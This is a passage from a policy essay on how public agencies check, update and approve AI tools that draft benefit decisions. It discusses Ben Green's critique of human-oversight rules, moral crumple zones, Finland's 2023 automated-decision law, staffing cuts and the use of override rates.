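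If the office knows that people without a lawyer appeal half as often as others with similar cases, it can count each of their successful appeals twice. This correction does not work for a group that never appeals. SSA has partly filled that gap by reviewing a random sample of favourable hearing decisions before paying the claimant. The SSA Office of the Inspector General puts the sample at 1.6 per cent of such decisions in 2014 and 2015. This review finds wrongful grants, but to find people who were wrongly refused and did not appeal, an agency has to sample unappealed refusals.

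Appeals are also slow. In January 2019, SSA claimants waited an average of 532 days for a hearing. A model drafting today's decisions could be several versions old by the time appeals reveal its mistakes, and the law may have changed. Engstrom and colleagues suggest sending extra reviewers to the cases where a model predicts that errors are most likely, and updating the model with what they find. This should find more errors per hour than waiting for appeals. The office would still need its random sample, because checking only the cases where it expects errors can't show how common errors are elsewhere.

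### Retraining is often the wrong repair

Once an office knows why a draft was wrong, it can retrain the model, rewrite the instructions the model receives with each case, or correct the documents the model uses.

Suppose 25 of the 40 genuine corrections concern a disease that is missing from the municipality's table. Adding one line to the table would fix all 25 errors by the next morning, and a lawyer could read the line and object to it. Another ten concern letters that the summary left out. An instruction to list every specialist's letter, with its page number, might prevent most of those. The remaining five are too few to justify retraining and may have nothing in common.

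Retraining makes more sense for a pattern that experienced staff recognise but can't easily write down, such as how much detail a good explanation needs. It requires many reliable examples and can change drafts unrelated to the original problem. Glaze and colleagues warn that inconsistent past decisions limit how well any model that learns from them can perform. They think filtering out the bad decisions may not be enough. They would first use training and software such as Insight to make people's decisions more consistent, then train a model on those decisions.

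New instructions can have side effects too. Yorke's eight set-ups differed in features such as whether the model saw examples or had to explain its reasoning. Their accuracy was almost the same, between 68.2 and 70.3 per cent, yet 24.3 per cent of the questions received different answers depending on the set-up. When Yorke ran one set-up five times unchanged, only 5.4 per cent of the answers varied between runs. The task left more room for variation than a benefit decision, where the law narrows the options, and newer models may be more consistent. But an overall accuracy figure could still hide a change that matters to individual applicants.

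Small technical changes can also alter how many answers people review. Yorke applied the same rule for sending doubtful answers to a person in different set-ups. It selected 0.9 per cent of the answers in one set-up and 41 per cent in another, mainly because of how the software extracted the model's confidence. A municipality that made a similar change could overload its caseworkers or leave them with almost nothing to review.

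### Approving each new version

A changed system needs fresh approval, even if the software keeps its name. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that most proposals for holding public algorithms to account assess a system at a single moment. US agencies' guidance emphasizes repeated evaluation more, which suits a system that learns. Roehl and Crompvoets likewise list continuous quality assurance among the main tasks for Danish authorities that automate decisions. The EU's AI Act will require a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, but not after changes that the supplier planned and assessed at the start.

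The office can test a new version before releasing it, using a fixed set of past cases kept out of training, whose outcomes people have checked blind. It should look at errors within groups of cases as well as the total. Suppose the old model gets 100 of 1,000 test cases wrong, including 10 of the 50 that involve rare diseases. The new model gets only 90 wrong, but 25 of those involve rare diseases. A manager who looked only at the total would release the new model, and families like Lund's would be worse off.

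Someone who knows the law also has to approve the change. When the inspector general audited Insight, SSA's policy office had not reviewed the flags, although each one applied an interpretation of the rules to thousands of decisions. The inspector general recommended such a review, and SSA agreed. A new line in the table of illnesses should also be reviewed, but small corrections, such as a misspelt place name, can go through without a review.

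If Lund appeals in six months, the municipality will need to know which version of the model, instructions and table produced the draft she received. Yorke's experiment shows how easily such records are lost. Someone deleted the cloud storage that held the raw answers from the first runs. The later runs used the supplier's general name for the model, which can point to a newer version over time, so Yorke can't separate the effect of the set-ups from any change in the model over five months. An office that stores a dated version number with the draft, the final decision and the reasons for any edit can at least run Lund's case again.

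### Whose data the corrections are

All these records contain personal information. Lund gave the municipality her son's hospital letters so that it could decide her claim, and using them to train a model is a different purpose that may need its own legal basis. Even with names removed, a rare disease, a child's age and a small town can be enough to identify the child. An office that changes only its table and instructions avoids most of this problem, because neither has to contain anything from the son's file.

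Agencies also tend to find new uses for data about corrections. SSA describes Insight's data on the content and quality of decisions as a resource for other technologies, including some for prediction and fraud. A claimant whose file was used to improve decision letters may not expect it to be used to train a fraud detector. SSA withholds the data from the public for privacy or security reasons, which protects claimants but also prevents outsiders from checking how well Insight works. SSA does publish yearly lists of the ten most common reasons courts gave for returning cases, covering 2010 to 2022. Such totals reveal little about any one person, and other agencies could publish the same for their overrides.

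## Ben Green's case for institutional oversight

Coded reasons, second reviews and planted errors are meant to improve human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) doubts that human review can work well enough to justify lawmakers' trust in it. He argues that people can't reliably correct algorithms, and that laws requiring them to try make it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms. He would rely mainly on institutional oversight, which would require an agency to justify an algorithm with evidence and win public approval before using it.

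### Forty-one policies

Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy and followed up academic articles and news reports. He also collected documents about two disputed kinds of American tool, the risk scores that criminal courts use and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. He kept the 41 documents that gave official rules or guidance on human oversight, and sorted them by what they mainly required:

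| Main requirement | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| A person keeps discretion over the decision | 14 | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making |
| Human involvement must be "meaningful" | 7 | Washington State's law on government use of facial recognition |

The survey shows the range of approaches better than it shows how common each one is. Ten of the 14 documents that stress discretion concern the American tools, which Green picked because they were controversial. Nine of the 20 in the first row are national laws that implement the GDPR. But his argument doesn't depend on the counts, because all three approaches assume that a person can tell when the software is wrong.

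### Why reviewers fail, according to Green

An agency can easily escape limits on "solely" automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. These limits also don't cover most of the tools that people protest about, because a human already makes the final decision. Twelve of the laws let people ask for human intervention after an automated decision, but Green points out that this puts the burden of asking on people the decision has already harmed.

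Green argues that discretion works little better, because people tend to follow and override algorithms at the wrong times. Police officers in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, with the kind of racial disparity already seen in Kentucky.

The guidance on "meaningful" oversight generally expects reviewers to have the authority and competence to disagree, to understand the system, and to weigh all relevant information. Green finds evidence against relying on any of these. In some experiments, people trusted wrong recommendations more when the software explained them. Automation bias has persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. A score can also influence people who don't follow it. Judges, law students and laypeople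 who saw risk scores in simulated cases gave risk more weight than they otherwise would have. In Karen Lund's case, a score for the severity of her son's illness could likewise draw the caseworker's attention away from who should care for him.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the underlying problem the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An agency adopts software because it seems to do a task better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to check it. Green thinks judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own.

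This argument is persuasive for predictions, because nobody can look up today whether a child will enter foster care in two years, but less so for summaries and drafts. Lund's caseworker could read sixty pages and find out whether the summary had left out a specialist's letter. The main obstacle is time, which an agency can provide if it is willing to pay for it.

### How a safeguard can protect a bad tool

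Green's second finding follows from the first. If reviewers can't fix a faulty algorithm, requiring review only makes it look safe.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but it let judges consult the scores in sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion and saw a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because scores that may not change any sentence cannot improve sentencing, which leaves no reason to use them.

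This criticism is a little hard on the court, since finding that a score made no difference to one defendant's sentence doesn't mean that scores may never make a difference. But the court did rely on judges to deal with the tool's weaknesses without evidence that they could. Green thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to show to judges at all.

Green applies the same reasoning to overrides. If an agency expects its staff to override an algorithm often because it makes mistakes, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Some faults would remain even if staff reviewed every case perfectly. If the Dutch caseworker who handled Nadia's childcare claim had checked every receipt correctly, the tax administration would still have singled her out partly because of her nationality.

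### Blame for the nearest person

After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers for how they used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated properly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they had chosen to use the system.

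Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A filter that had been causing trouble for weeks clogged, and workers trying to clear it accidentally cut off the cooling water. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and water drained away. Nothing in the control room directly showed the water level in one of the main tanks, so the operators relied on an indirect reading, which was wrong. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran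 a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse. She objects that the headline left out the managers who had put off repairs, the designers of the control room and the regulators who had neglected the valves. Lund's municipality could similarly blame her caseworker, saying truthfully that the caseworker should have opened the file without mentioning that it allowed ten minutes per case.

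Blame sometimes falls on ministers rather than the official closest to the decision, as when the Dutch cabinet resigned over childcare benefits. European data protection law also normally holds the agency responsible, but it doesn't stop a manager from disciplining staff or a minister from blaming one official for a failure of the system.

### What an agency would have to prove

Green's alternative would apply to high-stakes decisions. The agency would go through these steps in order:

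1. It checks whether the use is one that society should rule out altogether. Green puts police facial recognition in this category, however accurate it becomes.
2. It works out how much discretion the decision needs.
3. It tests whether the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for what is at stake. The source code, training data and development process must be open to inspection.
4. If people are to work with the algorithm, it tests whether they can oversee it and whether it improves their decisions. Laypeople try it first because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then practitioners do, before anyone uses it on a real case. The agency also plans how to monitor oversight after the launch.
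5. It publishes a written justification, including this evidence, and waits for the public or an elected body to approve it.

The second and third steps together determine the algorithm's role:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps | Only people |
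| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps |

Lund's claim doesn't fit in one cell, because calculating her lost wages and choosing her son's carer need different amounts of discretion. An agency would have to split such a claim into parts and justify the software separately for each.

The third step requires open code and training data. Google and OpenAI don't publish either for their main language models, so the tools in Nevada and at the Home Office would fail this step however well they performed. Performance on the agency's own cases seems a better test, because an outsider can learn more from a thousand checked drafts than from the code of such a large model.

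Green suggests adapting existing procedures to obtain public approval. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a city department must publish a report on any surveillance technology it wants to use, and the city council discusses it in public before voting. Federal agencies could use the process they already follow to make regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and explain how they responded.

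But approval by elected officials doesn't guarantee scrutiny. Nevada's elected leaders approved the contract for the state's drafting tool on a justification that didn't show whether referees could catch the model's mistakes. Public comment can also be slow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how a US air quality rule took three years and 700,000 comments to change one number. A language model could be several versions out of date by then. So the approval would have to cover a type of use and a standard of evidence, and the agency would have to show that each new version meets that standard.

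### Three replies to Green

Some reviewers catch errors, as Allegheny's call screeners did when a fault gave them wrong scores. Green mentions that study but gives more weight to research in which wrong output made experts' judgements worse. Several of the experiments he relies on used laypeople or simulated cases, whereas the screeners were handling real cases and had their own evidence. His evidence is a good reason to test reviewers, but it doesn't show that every group will fail.

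How well human review performs also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose officials working alone get 12 per cent of cases wrong, the model alone gets 8 per cent wrong, and officials who review the model's output get 9 per cent wrong. The reviewers have made the model's results slightly worse, as Green would expect, but applicants are still better off than when officials worked alone. If the law doesn't allow the model to decide alone, 9 per cent is the lowest error rate available. The tool might even pass Green's own test of whether an algorithm improves human decisions.

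The second reply is that an agency may not be able to get the evidence in advance. Staff who have used a tool for a year may behave differently from staff in an afternoon's experiment, and Green himself cites research showing that judges' use of risk scores changed over time. Rare errors are also hard to find. If an agency tests a model and its reviewers on 300 old cases and finds no serious mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 100 cases a year in an office that decides 10,000.

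These are reasons to start small, and Green asks only for preliminary tests that suggest an improvement, followed by monitoring. An agency could begin with closed cases and then run a short trial on live ones, with specialists checking everything. The Home Office ran such a trial of its asylum summaries in 2024, but then rolled them out without knowing whether caseworkers could catch the faulty ones.

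Finally, removing the official who signs can leave the citizen with nobody to talk to. Lund can ring her caseworker and mention the specialist's letter, which a report on the model's accuracy would not let her do. Green doesn't propose removing people from decisions like hers, and says the answer is "certainly not" to let algorithms run alone. But a government looking for savings might use his argument that reviewers are ineffective and ignore his demand for proof and public approval.

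### Finland's law on decisions without a signature

Finland has dropped individual approval for some decisions and replaced it with other duties. The country's constitution makes officials personally responsible for the lawfulness of what they do, which is hard to apply when software issues the decision. In practice, errors in automated taxation had affected thousands of people, as Hirvonen (2023) notes in *Just accountability structures*. An earlier bill would have made an agency's director general answerable for every automated decision, but parliament's constitutional committee objected that this was artificial.

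The present rules took effect on 1 May 2023. The first of two acts, Finlands författningssamling's *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023), lets an authority close a case without a person checking and approving the result, on these conditions:

- Nothing in the case calls for case-by-case judgement, or an official has already judged the parts that do.
- The software follows rules that people wrote in advance on the basis of the law.
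- The person can ask the authority, free of charge, to reconsider the whole decision. This isn't required if the authority granted the request and nobody else is affected.
- The person learns that the decision was automated and where to find the authority's published decision to introduce the system.

Software generally may not decide a request for reconsideration. Since January 2024, an exception has let Finnish Customs grant such requests automatically, but an official must still issue any refusal.

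The second act, Finlands författningssamling's *Lag om ändring av lagen om informationshantering inom den offentliga förvaltningen* (2023), assigns responsibility for the system. Before launching it, the authority must adopt a formal decision that gives the legal grounds and names whoever made it, then publish the decision online. The authority must document the software's rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful, including how they avoid discrimination and how the system gives reasons. Someone must check and approve those documents. The authority must also appoint a person responsible for quality before the launch and after any change, and a person responsible for monitoring and errors. For at least five years after each decision, it must be able to show which rules applied and where a human took part. Public employees who do these jobs face the same criminal liability as officials,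 except that a court can't remove them from their posts as a penalty.

Under such a law, Lund's municipality could not automatically refuse her because a disease was missing from a table. An official would first have to judge how ill her son was and who should care for him. The software could then calculate the payment and issue the decision. If the calculation was wrong, the municipality would have to correct the fault promptly and record its effects, and Lund could find out who had introduced the system.

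Like Green's proposal, the law lets software decide where little discretion is needed and requires a public justification first. But the authority approves its own system, without a public vote. It must document errors, though the act doesn't expressly require it to publish them. An applicant who receives a wrong decision has to notice the mistake and ask for reconsideration, the kind of remedy Green considers weak. According to the University of Helsinki's *Empowering Citizens*, the researchers Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko have similarly complained that digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers. Unlike other Finnish decisions, an automated one doesn't have to name a person who can give further information. The worry about having nobody to address is therefore partly justified, although an official will handle any request for reconsideration.

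Hirvonen has doubts about the criminal liability. Research on safety in medicine and transport suggests that people report fewer mistakes when they fear punishment, so officials might hesitate to record errors even when the law requires it. It may also be impossible to trace a fault to one person because so many people help to build these systems, which would leave the liability mostly symbolic. She would keep personal responsibility but reserve punishment for serious cases, such as ignoring an obvious risk. She also thinks clear duties protect staff from unfair blame. This partly answers Elish, because the person who approves a set of rules has far more control over the outcome than a caseworker who signs the result.

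The law does much less for the kinds of system used in Nevada and Britain. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, doesn't use AI that learns from data for its automated decisions. The government holds that national law bars public bodies from using AI systems for this purpose, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *EU AI Act latest regulatory developments in Finland*. PRH, the patent and registration office, explains that a decision doesn't count as automated if software drafts it and an official verifies and finalises it. A model that drafted refusals for officials to sign would therefore fall outside these duties, while a simple program that applied fixed rules would have to meet them. The Ministry of Justice may close that gap. In March 2026 it was studying the conditions for using AI at every stage of a case, according to a letter from Meritähti (2026), a specialist there.

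### Fewer people to do the reviewing

AlgorithmWatch reported that Finnish authorities automated decisions partly because they had to do more with less money. American agencies face the same pressure. Caputo notes that federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI while the government has been cutting its expert staff.

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he told a conference (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He was talking about AI agents that work on computer networks, so this isn't evidence that the department has stopped reviewing decisions about people. He also wanted the agents to have minimal privileges and the department to monitor them continuously. These precautions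 are easier to apply to a network tool than to a benefit refusal, which can harm someone even if no permissions are exceeded.

In July 2026, officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that AI would not replace the people who process veterans' claims, while Democrats in Congress worried about staffing levels. Representative Nikki Budzinski said some employees had reported that the claims technology was producing incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Her account is second-hand and doesn't establish how often this happens. But keeping human processors doesn't ensure that such errors are caught, because an agency can assign a person to every claim and still leave that person too little time to find mistakes.

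Suppose ten reviewers each work seven hours a day and share 140 drafts, so they have 30 minutes per draft. If the agency cuts four of the posts, the other six have 18 minutes. Every letter still carries a signature, so applicants can't see the cut. If a proper review takes half an hour, the six can manage only 84 drafts a day, and the agency has to let the other 56 wait, hire more staff, or issue some without review. Finland's law at least requires an authority to state openly which decisions nobody checks, while an agency that spreads six people over 140 drafts makes a similar choice without disclosing it.

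### Override rates and written reasons

Most agencies will not adopt Green's whole scheme soon, but they could start with smaller parts of it, such as tracking how often staff override the software. Under some of the guidance Green surveyed, decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But a low override rate can also mean that the algorithm is good, as Austria's job-centre scores showed, so no single rate can serve as a pass mark.

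Changes in the override rate over time, and differences between groups, are more useful than the rate alone. If the rate falls from 12 to 3 per cent in a year when neither the model nor the caseload has changed, reviewers may have stopped checking the recommendations carefully. Green suggests comparing rates between racial groups, and an agency could do the same for men and women. Suppose a model recommends granting 500 claims from men and 500 from women, and officials overturn 8 per cent of the men's and 16 per cent of the women's. The gap of 8 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 claims in each group, the margin would be about 13 points, and the agency couldn't tell whether the gap was due to chance.

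Even when there is a clear gap between women and men, someone has to read the files to find out why. The officials may be prejudiced, or the model may be missing something that affects more women than men. Planting errors would help show whether the reviewers can recognise a bad recommendation.

The other measure is written justification. Green lists Allegheny County's rules for rejecting a recommendation among the practices that researchers should test. Such rules produce a record but can discourage disagreement, as with the Home Office's enforcement tool. He reports better evidence for asking reviewers to write down a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. At three minutes each, writing these down for 140 cases would take one reviewer a full seven-hour day, on top of the time needed to read the files. An agency that can't do this for every case could require it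 only for refusals or for a random sample.

Agencies can also write justifications where no public body has to approve them. Caputo proposes a dossier for each AI system that records its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Under this proposal, courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. This would give agencies a reason to collect evidence, and one evaluation could serve thousands of decisions. To meet Green's objection, the dossier would also have to record how many wrong drafts human reviewers catch and how many minutes they have for each draft.
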